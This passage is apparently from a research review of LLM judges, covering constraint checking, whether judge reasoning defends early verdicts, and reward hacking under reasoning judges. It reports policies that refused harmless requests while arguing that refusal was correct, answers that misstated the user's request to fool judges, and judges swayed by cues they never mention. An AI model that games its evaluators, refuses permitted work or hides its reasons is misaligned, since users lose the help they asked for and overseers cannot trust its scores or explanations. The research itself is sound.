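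Both judges did better with a list and no reasoning than with reasoning and no list. The difference is small for GLM-4.6 (0.284 against 0.270) and larger for Qwen-3-32B (0.253 against 0.129). The list may not explain the whole difference, because a judge with a list also scores each answer alone instead of comparing two. Liu and colleagues found on LLMBar that looking at one answer at a time can itself help.

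Judge-trained models don't seem to have learned this skill. A 32B version of RM-R1 scored 0.052 when comparing whole answers, about the same as plain Qwen 2.5 72B (0.048) and well below QwQ (0.178).

Repeating the check helped too. When GLM-4.6 checked each list five times and took the majority verdict, its correlation rose from 0.422 to 0.484. The same procedure raised Qwen-3-32B's correlation by only 0.011. Voting can correct errors that vary from run to run, but it can't catch a violation that the judge misses nearly every time.

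The list's advantage did not carry over to a more practical task. Wen and colleagues had judges pick the best of eight answers to each of 300 new instructions. Eight of the twelve general models picked better answers by comparing them whole than by using a list. GPT-5-mini's picks, for example, satisfied 83.8% of constraints when it used a list and 85.7% when it didn't. This may be because a judge that misses most violations gives full marks to several answers and then can't use the list to choose among them. Wen and colleagues scored such ties as the average of the tied answers.

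### Violations made to order

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found in *SEQUOR*'s judge test that violations were easier to recognize than compliance. They paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had two commercial models each write two answers per pair, instructing them to satisfy the constraint in one and violate it in the other. The judge saw one answer and one constraint at a time.

The judges included two versions of Qwen3-235B, one plain and one trained to reason. The plain version judged 98.1% of the violating answers correctly, but only 84.9% of the compliant ones. The reasoning version scored 98.4% and 87.9%. With about 1,000 answers of each kind, the 3-point gain on compliant answers is roughly two standard errors. Accuracy on the violating answers had little room to improve.

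*SEQUOR* and *IF-RewardBench* seem to contradict each other mainly because their violating answers were made differently. A model told to break the instruction "Give only the names" will write a paragraph on each river. A model told to follow it is more likely, when it fails, to add a stray heading or a remark that all three rivers reach the sea. *SEQUOR* tests judges on blatant violations like the first, while those in *IF-RewardBench* are mostly slips like the second.

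The different mix of answers can't account for the gap. Half of the answers in *SEQUOR* violate their constraint, whereas only a quarter of the constraints in *IF-RewardBench* are violated, and a rarer label tends to have a lower F1. But if the plain Qwen3-235B judge kept its *SEQUOR* error rates on the *IF-RewardBench* mix, its F1 on violations would be

$$\frac{2 \times 0.254 \times 0.981}{2 \times 0.254 \times 0.981 + 0.254 \times 0.019 + 0.746 \times 0.151} \approx 0.81,$$

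which is higher than the 0.744 of the human annotators. The violations themselves must be easier, or the constraints clearer.

The constraints were probably clearer, because Canaverde and colleagues had already removed those on which three judges often disagreed. All three were among the four judges tested. The labels may also make compliance look harder to recognize than it is. If a model tries to satisfy a constraint and fails, its answer is still labeled compliant, and a judge that correctly marks it noncompliant loses a point. Canaverde and colleagues inspected only a subset of the answers by hand.

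The descriptions in the rivers pair are a blatant violation, much like those in *SEQUOR*. A strong current judge would almost certainly detect them if asked whether the answer contains only names. If it still picks that answer when comparing the two, it probably either didn't check the constraint or gave the violation too little weight.

### A violation somewhere in a long document

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) test whether models can draft long documents in which each section has its own constraints. To check their judge, they had people label 305 cases, each pairing an answer with one constraint on its content, such as a table that a particular section must include. The answer satisfied the constraint in 227 cases and violated it in 78.

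| Judge | What it sees | Violations caught, of 78 | Satisfied constraints wrongly faulted, of 227 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | The whole document | 4 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | The relevant passage | 49 | 96 |
| Gemma-4-31B | The whole document | 10 | 3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | The relevant passage | 33 | 6 |

Given the whole document, Qwen2.5-32B accepted 279 of the 305 cases and Gemma-4-31B accepted 292. The prompt named the constraint, so the judges can't have overlooked it in the instruction. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that the judges mostly failed to find the passage the constraint applied to.

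This explanation fits Gemma-4-31B well, since the passage alone let it catch 23 more violations with 3 more false alarms. It fits Qwen2.5-32B less well. That judge caught 45 more violations but wrongly faulted 74 more satisfied constraints, so its accuracy fell from 69% to 59% even though its macro-F1 rose from 0.444 to 0.558. The sample may explain part of this, because Goldstein and colleagues chose cases partly based on this judge's earlier verdicts. Cases it had rejected make up almost half the sample, probably a larger share than in ordinary use.

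Gemma-4-31B missed 45 of the 78 violations even when given the relevant passage. Goldstein and colleagues don't say whether it reasoned at length, so the test can't show how much reasoning would help. A reasoning judge could in principle find the relevant passage itself and quote it before checking it.

### Errors that better checking can't remove

Judges miss violations for several reasons, and better checking can help with most of them. A judge that overlooks constraints in a long instruction needs a list of them, and one that loses track in a long answer needs the relevant passage. A program can check for the letter "e" more reliably than any judge. Reasoning helps somewhat, though even the best reasoning judge in *IF-RewardBench* missed around 40% of violations. Vague constraints will be harder to handle. Judges fell furthest behind people on constraints about style and role-play, and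 Wen and colleagues doubt that a yes-or-no verdict suits these constraints.

Better checking doesn't help when a judge sees the violation and prefers the answer anyway. Wen and colleagues found such cases where the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing rules, conflicts with the user's request. In one case, the system prompt requires a single sentence in double quotation marks, and the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The system prompt should take precedence. GLM-4.6 correctly wrote that only one answer followed the system prompt, then chose the other because it thought the user's latest request mattered more. GPT-5-mini also chose the answer that broke the system prompt, partly because that answer gave more substantive reasons for visiting Algiers, the subject of the question.

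In a group of 50 instructions where such conflicts are frequent, most judges ranked the answers worse than chance when they compared whole responses. GLM-4.6 had a correlation of −0.568 and QwQ −0.324, and only Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini had positive correlations. In GLM-4.6's error, another instruction, rather than polish, outweighed the rule, so it is not quite an outweighed violation in the sense used so far. GPT-5-mini's reason comes closer to one. Both judges needed to know which consideration comes first, and they couldn't have learned that by reading the answers more carefully.

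A list of constraints can avoid this problem when someone else has already set the priorities. On all the instructions with system prompts, including those without a conflict, GLM-4.6's correlation was 0.189 when it compared whole answers and 0.409 when it had a list of the constraints that applied. Adding up the verdicts by formula goes further, because the judge can't let good writing make up for a failed constraint. The bare list of rivers passes all three constraints, and the answer with descriptions passes two. Polish could still affect the judge's verdict on a single constraint. The formula also treats all constraints as equally important. A bare list that named the Danube instead of the Rhône would also pass two, and someone would still have to decide whether a wrong river is worse than an unwanted description.

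## Whether the reasoning produces the verdict or defends it

A list of constraints or a rule of precedence can help only if the judge's verdict depends on its reasoning. A judge that settles on the river descriptions as soon as it has read them could work through the whole list and still return its original verdict. This suspicion underlies the 2023 remark by Zeng and colleagues about biased explanations. The argument has three premises.

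1. Given an off-instruction pair, the judge leans towards the polished answer at once, before it has written any reasoning.
2. The text that follows conforms to this lean, supplying reasons for it without testing it.
3. A longer text has room for more reasons, and a model picks each word in light of the words before it, so every argument for the descriptions makes the next one more likely.

The conclusion is that more reasoning entrenches the error.

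It helps to write down what the premises imply for accuracy. Let *L* be the share of pairs on which the judge first leans towards the wrong answer, *r* the share of those wrong leans that its reasoning corrects, and *s* the share of right leans that its reasoning overturns. Then

$$\text{accuracy after reasoning} = (1-L)(1-s) + L\,r.$$

If premise 1 holds, *L* is large. If premise 2 holds, *r* and *s* are near zero, so accuracy stays close to 1 − *L* however long the judge reasons. If premise 3 also holds, *r* shrinks as the text gets longer.

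Even if all three hold, the judge's final verdicts are no less accurate than its first leans. Accuracy drops below 1 − *L* only if reasoning overturns more correct leans than wrong ones, and overturning a lean is the opposite of defending it. So the argument can't by itself explain why DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ did worse than their plain counterparts on BiasBench. Either their first leans were worse, or their reasoning overturned some correct ones.

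### Three traces, one wrong verdict

Suppose that three judges prefer the river descriptions, and that each leaves a short trace, the usual name for a model's written reasoning.

| What went wrong | The trace |
|---|---|
| The judge missed the violation | Both lists are correct. The second also tells the reader something about each river, so it is better. |
| The judge outweighed the violation | The user wanted names only, and the second answer ignores that. Its sentences are short and true, though, and most people would welcome them, so it is better. |
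| The judge defended an early preference | Someone who can't place these rivers gets little from a bare list. The second answer is clearer and more complete, so it is better. |

The third trace is a defence of the verdict only if the bold type and the heading had already decided it. A judge whose verdict was decided that way could also have written the first or the second trace, word for word.

A trace can also mislead about the first two errors. A model may have registered the difference internally even if its trace never mentions "Give only the names", or it may quote the constraint as a formality, with no chance that the quotation would change anything.

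### Tests that change something

Four interventions could help to separate the three cases.

| Intervention | Violation missed | Violation outweighed | Early preference defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand a verdict before any reasoning | Either answer | Either answer | The descriptions |
| Stop the trace at several points and demand a verdict at each | Drifts to the descriptions during the comparison | May favor the bare list just after the trace names the violation | The descriptions every time |
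| Add a sentence that names the violation, then let the judge continue | Switches to the bare list | No change, since the trace already names it | No change, but new reasons appear |
| Remove the bold type and the heading, and keep the sentences | No change | No change | Switches, though the stated reasons still apply |

For the first test, the experimenter must measure which verdict the judge favors before the reasoning trace begins. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of judges that rarely return verdicts such as "conflicting" even when the rules allow them, instead measured the probabilities of the competing verdict words at the end of the trace. That didn't work, because the judge had already settled on a verdict in its written reasoning, and the verdict word only repeated it.

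The second test comes from work on reasoning in general. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, credit early-answer measures to a 2023 paper by Lanham and colleagues, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A competent judge may recognize immediately that the second answer adds too much and use the rest of its trace to confirm this, so it would give the same verdict wherever the trace was stopped. A constant verdict on its own therefore doesn't show that the reasoning only defends a verdict already reached.

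In the third test, a judge that continues reasoning after an edit may contradict the inserted sentence, or give it extra weight because it looks like a hint. It is best to test both adding mention of the violation to traces that lack it and deleting it from traces that have it.

The closest evidence on judges comes from the fourth kind of test, which uses labels and reported majorities as irrelevant cues, and from measurements inside the network. Neither involves editing a reasoning judge's trace on a pair of answers where one breaks the instruction.

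### The first lean

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, come closest to testing premise 1 on the right material. They ran 50 open models on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and read each verdict from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible verdict words, averaged over both orders of the answers. The verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, and 36 of the 50 judges scored below chance, although the median judge scored 89% on easy pairs. If the judges gave these verdicts without reasoning first, as the method suggests, most of them lean towards the wrong answer on these pairs.

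Besides the lean, the models contain information about the human label. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to predict that label. It reached 84.6% accuracy without any change to the judges. The probe could have done well just by detecting length, since always picking the shorter answer scores 79.9% on these pairs. After they removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, the probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels. On a subset balanced for length, the probe scored 68.4% and the judges' verdicts scored 48.2%.

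So a judge can lean towards the polished answer while its activations carry information that favors the plain one. This weakens the argument, because later reasoning could draw on that information instead of the lean. But it may not, since the probe learned what to look for from human labels, which a judge doesn't have. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a preference can be decoded from the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the decoded information to decide. They make the first two claims and leave the third open.

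They also edited the activations of 41 of the judges. In a typical network, the edits began to change the verdict about 58% of the way through the layers, but the verdict became readable only at about 91%. These depths are for the computation of a single word, so we can't infer from them that a judge decides early in a trace of several hundred words.

In a more informative intervention, the researchers found a direction in the activations that corresponds to length and removed it. This eliminated the judges' bias towards longer answers, but their agreement with the human labels stayed the same. If that bias had been the only cause of their errors, removing it should have made them more accurate.

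*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews evidence that a reasoning model's hidden states indicate whether its answer will be correct before the model has written out its reasoning, so one can stop the model early with little or no loss. The review isn't about judging, but it makes it plausible that judges also decide early. Their early decisions would not necessarily be bad.

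### How often reasoning must overturn the lean

Premise 2 is false for at least one model, provided that the verdict it gives with reasoning switched off is a fair stand-in for its first lean. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Qwen3 4B scored 60.1% on Chat Hard without reasoning and 78.8% with it. That puts *L* at 0.399. Since *s* can't be negative, the formula gives

$$r \ge \frac{0.788 - 0.601}{0.399} \approx 0.47.$$

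Reasoning must have corrected at least 47% of the verdicts the model would otherwise have got wrong, and more than that if it also made some correct verdicts wrong.

The same calculation for Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model in that comparison, gives a bound of only 4%, so its scores are compatible with reasoning that almost never changes the verdict. The argument could be true only of some judges, since a weak model may well rationalize where a stronger one checks.

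The model's verdict without reasoning may also be a poor stand-in for its first lean in reasoning mode, which might be better. The second test would settle this by forcing verdicts at points along the reasoning trace.

### Labels on summaries of equal quality

Tapwal and colleagues set out to measure rationalization directly. From a set of 1,000 summaries, they mostly used pairs in which one language model had paraphrased the same content twice. They labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by a traditional program, then asked judges which was better. In the "true" condition, they attached the labels in one arrangement, and in "flip" they swapped them. In "placebo" they used a credible-sounding badge that conveys no information, and in "blind" they showed no labels.

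The judges were five plain models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a simple prompt that asked for a verdict and a short explanation, they chose the first summary this often in 1,000 comparisons:

| Judge | No labels | "True" labels | Inverted labels | Uninformative badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
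| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Displaying labels affected the judges' choices much more than which summary carried which label. Tapwal and colleagues attribute the very large jump from the first column to the second to anchoring on the label. But if the judges preferred whichever summary carried the language-model label, inverting the labels in the third column should have moved them to the second summary. Three of the five didn't change at all, and the other two still heavily favored the first. Most of the judges also showed a placebo effect of similar size, which supports the same conclusion.

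When both summaries were the same text under different labels, the judges declared a tie at least 976 times in 1,000. Evidently, a label couldn't create a preference when the texts were identical.

The experiment also included a reversal test, in which the judges first decided under inverted labels and were then told the true ones. They changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, which Tapwal and colleagues also interpret as anchoring. But Mistral, which chose the first summary every time under either labeling, still changed its verdict in 76% of cases. The judges may have reversed their verdicts because they were told the earlier labels were wrong, regardless of what those labels were.

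What about the explanations? Among comparisons where the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues report that explanations drifted by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. They define the drift between two explanations *x* and *y* as

$$\delta(x,y) = \frac{1-\cos(x,y)}{2},$$

where the cosine compares numerical representations of the texts. A drift of 0.75 corresponds to a cosine of −0.5. Two unrelated texts usually score around zero or higher, so two accounts of the same verdict on the same summaries should hardly ever be that far apart. The published figure may really be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines. Either way, it is poor evidence for how much the explanations changed.

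A second measure was whether the explanation's wording was closer to the description of the favored label or to that of the other label. Random choice would score 0.5. Mistral scored highest, at about 0.43, followed by Llama at 0.25 to 0.35, and the others scored 0.10 or less.

Tapwal and colleagues came closest to testing polish when they padded one summary with fluent, redundant text, or rewrote it in a more confident tone, without using labels. Padding moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the padded summary, and 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that matched the cue. When the prompt told the judge to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, those shares rose to 9% to 14% and 48% to 70%. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' aspect-by-aspect prompt lowered accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. A prompt that made the judge lock its evidence before scoring largely removed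 the effect.

None of these figures has a confidence interval. A more basic limitation is that the output format in both prompts, as printed, puts the verdict before the explanation. An explanation written after the verdict can't have produced it, so the study measures how such explanations vary with a cue, not whether reasoning written beforehand would have steered the judge.

### A false majority

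*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* does include models that reason first. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues added a line to each pair of answers saying that 90% of people believed the worse one was better. They told the judges to respond with only a letter, so the plain judges answered at once, while the reasoning judges wrote a reasoning trace first. The pairs came from four sets of human preferences, 100 from each, and the accuracies are averages of three runs.

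| Judge | Reasoning | Emerton | Orca | Python | Truthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 70% → 25% | 78% → 42% | 75% → 45% | 62% → 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 73% → 37% | 71% → 54% | 74% → 58% | 63% → 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 75% → 19% | 67% → 35% | 85% → 55% | 68% → 40% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | Yes | 73% → 29% | 70% → 35% | 65% → 53% | 62% → 42% |
| GPT-4o | No | 76% → 65% | 72% → 65% | 79% → 72% | 65% → 61% |

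The reasoning judge's score fell less than its plain counterpart's in seven of the eight matched comparisons, so the researchers' table doesn't support their claim that reasoning models "tend to be more vulnerable" to majority opinion. They based that claim on R1's fall from 73% to 37% on Emerton, but V3 fell from 70% to 25% on the same pairs. Across all four sets, V3 averaged 71% without the cue and 39% with it, while R1 averaged 70% and 50%. The 11-point gap with the cue is about three standard errors, treating each set as 100 independent pairs. Reasoning seems to have given some protection, though GPT-4o, which didn't reason, fell the least.

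This counts against premise 3, at least for R1. The cue was in the prompt, so any influence it had was present before R1 began its reasoning trace. If writing more text entrenched that influence, R1 should have followed the majority at least as often as V3.

Wang and colleagues also tested a general instruction to check one's own reasoning for bias on the Truthy pairs. It raised R1's accuracy under the cue from 50% to 57%, left V3's at 43%, and lowered no judge's score. A more specific instruction, to make up their own minds before considering what others think, raised R1 to 68% and V3 to 72%. Both then scored higher than they had without the cue, so they were evidently able to disregard the majority but had not been doing so.

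In the published example of an R1 trace, the question is what Corelli has a passion for. R1 first writes that both answers give the same facts, which they do. It then writes that 90% preferred the first answer and suggests that it must be missing something. Next it finds that the first answer provides more context, and picks it. Wang and colleagues interpret such traces as the model revising its standards to match the majority while still appearing independent.

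The second half of the example does look like rationalization, since the new criterion appears only after the cue and favors the same answer. But the first half doesn't fit premise 1, because the trace opens with no preference between the answers. The reason for the later change is also explicit in the trace. In another example, R1 finds textual evidence against an answer about Russian serfdom, then accepts the answer because a professor is said to endorse it. A reader of either trace could identify the reasoning to distrust. Both are selected examples that the researchers condensed and annotated, so they don't show how often R1's traces make such influences explicit.

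Wang and colleagues also found that text that looks like deliberation could sway judges. When they inserted a repeated "wait" followed by "let me think about it" between the two answers, preferences moved towards the later answer. They suggest that reasoning models treat whatever comes later as a conclusion. However, V3 showed a similar pattern, and long reasoning can't be the cause there because V3 doesn't do it. The researchers attribute V3's behaviour to training data that the DeepSeek models share. V3's preference for the later answer was also stronger to begin with. On Emerton, with no phrase inserted, V3 was right 93% of the time when the better answer came second and 39% when it came first. R1's figures were 85% and 60%.

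### Whether a judge mentions what swayed it

R1 is unusually open about the majority compared with judges not trained to reason. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of answers, swapped the labels, and checked the verdicts and stated reasons. In one test, they dated one answer to 1950 and the other to 2025. On 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o picked the first answer by 30 percentage points, but GPT-4o never mentioned the dates in its reasons. On creative writing, the change for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points, and it never mentioned the dates either. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already reported that judges justify such verdicts by the quality of the content and don't mention the label.

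Two of the six judges often mentioned the dates on factual questions, Gemma 3 27B in 46% of its reasons and the plain Qwen3-235B in 57%. Their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On creative writing, they mentioned the dates 0% and 5% of the time, and their verdicts shifted nearly as much. How often they mentioned the dates depended on the task, but they weren't more resistant on the task where they mentioned them more.

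These judges also had to name their choice before giving a reason, so their failure to mention an influence is weak evidence about reasoning written before the verdict. For reasoning models, Tapwal and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which found that such models seldom mention a hint in the prompt even when it has clearly influenced their answers. The report studied models answering questions, not judging. Together with the Corelli trace, it suggests that a reasoning judge will sometimes mention what influenced its verdict but often won't.

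How much of this carries over to polish is uncertain, because polish is part of the answer, while a date or a reported majority is outside it. The reported majority may also be relevant, since the labels in that experiment were human preferences and a real 90% majority would be good evidence about those. When the questions had factual answers that a judge could check, the same cue lowered R1's and V3's scores by only two or three points on average. A judge can also check whether an answer follows "Give only the names", which is some reason to expect less damage on the rivers pair than on Emerton.

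The other difference makes rationalization harder to detect. A 2025 date is not an acceptable reason to prefer an answer, so a judge swayed by it leaves it out of its explanation, and the experimenter can expose the omission by swapping the dates. A judge swayed by the polish of the river descriptions can accurately call them clear, detailed and helpful. Counting how often the judge mentions the cue would then make its explanations look faithful, whether or not those qualities affected its decision.

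## What happens when a model is trained to please a reasoning judge

A fixed set of test pairs shows how a judge evaluates existing answers. When a developer uses the same judge to train another model, the answers change in response to its verdicts. The model being trained, usually called the policy, is trained by reinforcement learning to write answers that the judge scores highly. If the judge overrates some kind of answer, the policy may end up writing little else. Researchers call this reward hacking.

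### Why a good test score doesn't settle the matter

A flaw can be too rare to show up in a test and still common enough for training to find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, express this as a product. If the policy writes *N* answers per training step, a share *p* of them have a particular flaw, and the judge accepts that flaw with probability *f*, then the expected number of flawed answers that earn a reward in each step is

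$$N \times p \times f.$$

Suppose that one answer in 10,000 refuses a harmless request, and that the judge accepts nine in ten of these refusals. LLMBar's 419 pairs contain 838 answers, so a test of that size would probably include no such refusal, and the judge's accuracy would look fine. A training run with 1,024 answers per step would reward about 110 refusals over 1,200 steps even if the refusal rate stayed the same. But the rate grows, because each reward makes further refusals more likely.

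Lyu and colleagues tested the formula on small policies that solve maths problems, after teaching most of them to produce certain flawed answers occasionally. Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the main runs, and each time they first exploited the flaw with the largest product. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of those runs. Even highly accurate judges were exploited on hard problems, one with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and one with 93.3% accuracy in one run of three.

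Studies from 2024 had already found only a loose connection between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trains. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation, and in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than the most accurate ones did. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) measures accuracy separately on an existing dataset and on answers the policy gave before training. The second measure is more relevant, but it becomes outdated as training changes the policy.

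### Plain and reasoning judges as trainers

The most direct test of reasoning judges in this role is *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, which a team from Meta and Yale published in March 2026. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the reference judge and set it to reason at length. They then trained smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models, on about 164,000 examples that the reference judge had scored from 0 to 9.

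The plain judges learned to output only a score. The reasoning judges first imitated gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, then went through reinforcement learning. For a predicted score *ŝ* and a reference score *s*, the reward was

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81},$$

so a judge that gave 7 where the reference gave 9 earned 0.95. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish their output in the right format.

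The researchers then trained three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) for up to 1,200 steps, with one of the small judges supplying the reward. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b scored each policy's answers to 1,000 instructions the policy had not trained on. If the small judge was a good substitute for gpt-oss-120b, their scores should have risen together.

With plain judges, the training judge's scores soon diverged from the reference judge's. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the reference judge fell. With larger plain judges, the reference scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but every policy trained with a plain judge showed severe reward hacking by the end. Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also got close to 9 from the training judge, but their reference scores kept rising, slowly until somewhere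 between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster.

The table compares each judge's agreement with the reference on a fixed test set to the outcome of training. An agreement score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is chance level.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 1.7B | 83.5 | Fell to a very low level |
| Plain, 4B | 87.0 | Fell |
| Plain, 8B | 87.8 | Fell |
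| Plain, 14B | 87.8 | Fell |
| Plain, 14B, with rubrics from the reference | 89.7 | Fell |
| Reasoning, 1.7B | 85.5 | Peaked higher than with the plain 1.7B judge, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 (88.7 in one chart) | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Fell |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |

Agreement on fixed answers barely predicted the outcome of training. The plain 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but the reference's ratings of its policy still fell. The 4B reasoning judge and the 8B judge trained by reinforcement learning alone had nearly the same agreement, yet the ratings rose for one policy and fell for the other.

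### Refusals that earned top marks

These figures make the reasoning judges look much better than the answers justify. The researchers read about 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it consistently declined the task and argued that declining was correct. For example, when a user asked for at least 350 words on which personal habits to change in order to succeed, the policy did not write the essay.

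These are extreme examples of answers that break the instruction. The river descriptions at least include the three names. The judge favored these answers because of a justification rather than detail or formatting, but the justification had the same effect as polish.

In its published reasoning about the essay, gpt-oss-120b repeats the request for 350 words, recognizes that the answer is a refusal, and recalls the rule that an answer should contain neither more nor less than the user asked for. It also considers whether the answer is an attempt to manipulate the score and decides that it isn't. Then it accepts the false claim that the request was not allowed and awards a 9. The judge noticed the violation but gave more weight to this claim, which its reasoning repeated when it should have rejected it. This is one example, but the high scores suggest that the judge accepted many such answers.

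The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with a baseline's. On creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, about level with DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On a set of difficult technical requests, it scored only 39.1%. The two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark, which the researchers attributed to differences between the base models.

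A second Llama policy, trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compared two answers at a time, did better. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult requests, compared with o3's 86.8% on the latter. Without the benchmark's correction for style, its scores were 99.2% and 97.2%. Its answers were also written to mislead the judge, partly by misstating what the user had asked for, and in the published example GPT-4.1 judged the answer against that false description. The 8-billion-parameter policy therefore matched o3 on the leaderboard even though it was not as good at the tasks.

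### Learning from a stronger judge's reasoning

The reinforcement-learning-only rows in the table come from an ablation in which the small judges were trained on gpt-oss-120b's scores but not its reasoning. These judges wrote their own reasoning before scoring. The reference's scores for policies trained with them still fell in much the same way as for policies trained with plain judges, so reasoning before scoring was not enough to prevent the decline.

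Giving the plain 14B judge rubrics raised its agreement from 87.8 to 89.7 but did not prevent reward hacking. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each instruction, and the judge used it both during its own training and when scoring the policy. An off-the-shelf Qwen3 4B judge, with reasoning on but no training on the reference's judgments, produced only limited improvement.

The amount of reasoning also mattered. The researchers trained 8B judges on shorter reasoning from gpt-oss-120b, averaging 43 tokens at low effort and 200 at medium, compared with 982 at high. The low-effort judges led to the worst reward hacking. The medium-effort judges produced stronger policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average these fell short of the policies trained with high-effort judges.

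*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* concludes that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning can be critical. But a judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b may also learn to accept the same bad arguments, in which case an argument that fools the small judge would also fool the reference. A judge that learned only the scores has different weaknesses, and exploiting those wouldn't raise the reference's scores. The experiment can't distinguish better judgment from shared weaknesses, since both raise the reference's scores. The refusals are better explained by shared weaknesses, at least late in training. The success with GPT-4.1 shows that imitation doesn't fully explain the results, although OpenAI made both models and they may have weaknesses in common.

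### Attempts to repair the prompt

The researchers designed the judges' prompt with care. They adapted it from the one Zeng and colleagues wrote for LLMBar and kept the rule that prioritizes following the instruction. They had seen manipulative answers in a preliminary study, so they added markers around the answer and a rule that any answer written to trick the judge should count as very poor.

After finding the refusals, the researchers changed the prompt's format, content and structure, described the pattern they wanted the judge to catch, and added rules to the system prompt. None of these changes made gpt-oss-120b detect the pattern reliably enough to stop the strategy from working. Putting the instruction first had helped GPT-4 with LLMBar's ready-made answers, but here the answer included a claim that the instruction should not apply, and the judge accepted it.

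With the plain 14B judge, the researchers also tried a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. The penalty did not prevent reward hacking at any of the four strengths they tested.

### When the reference can be fooled too

The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, is itself a reasoning judge. If a policy has found a way to fool it, high scores show only that the policy satisfies this judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking by having a stronger judge from a different model family score the same answers as the training judge, but warns that the stronger judge is not ground truth. In the March experiment, gpt-oss-120b was stronger than the small Qwen judges and came from a different family, but comparing its scores with theirs would still have missed the refusals.

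The closest later experiment got nearly the opposite result using a plain reference judge, one that gives verdicts without reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested creative writing, and its reference was a Qwen3 32B model trained on Reddit votes on stories. At every size from 0.6B to 14B, reasoning judges agreed with the reference on fixed pairs more often than plain judges did. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with a plain judge reached the higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of direct comparisons.

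Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and judges trained that way did badly in March too, so the two results are easier to reconcile than they seem. They had also tried training a 4B judge to imitate the written reasoning of Qwen3 32B, but it agreed with the reference on only 64.7% of pairs, compared with 83.2% after reinforcement learning. The reference produced no written reasoning, so none of their judges could learn from it as the successful judges in March had learned from gpt-oss-120b. In both experiments, the judge that trained the preferred policy was usually the one whose training and output most resembled the reference's. Raychev and colleagues raise shared preferences between the reference and the plain judges as a possible explanation, but did not test it.

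Policies trained with plain judges also earned high ratings with odd answers. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the plain-trained policy at its peak opened with the same line. A different plain judge compared 80 pairs of stories from two settings and preferred the plain-trained policy's story in 42, which is close to chance. Stories seldom have constraints as firm as "Give only the names", so the experiment doesn't show which kind of judge better enforces such constraints.

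Researchers can check a policy's answers to maths problems without a reference judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies against judges that answered only yes or no, without reasoning first. Under a 3B Qwen judge, a 0.5B policy's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Average accuracy rose by no more than 4 points in any of the 12 combinations of policy and judge. A 1.5B policy rewarded for correct answers gained 5.4 points under the same recipe, so the judge was limiting its improvement. The 0.5B policy made no detectable gain even with that reward. Judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers at the start tended to be harder to fool.

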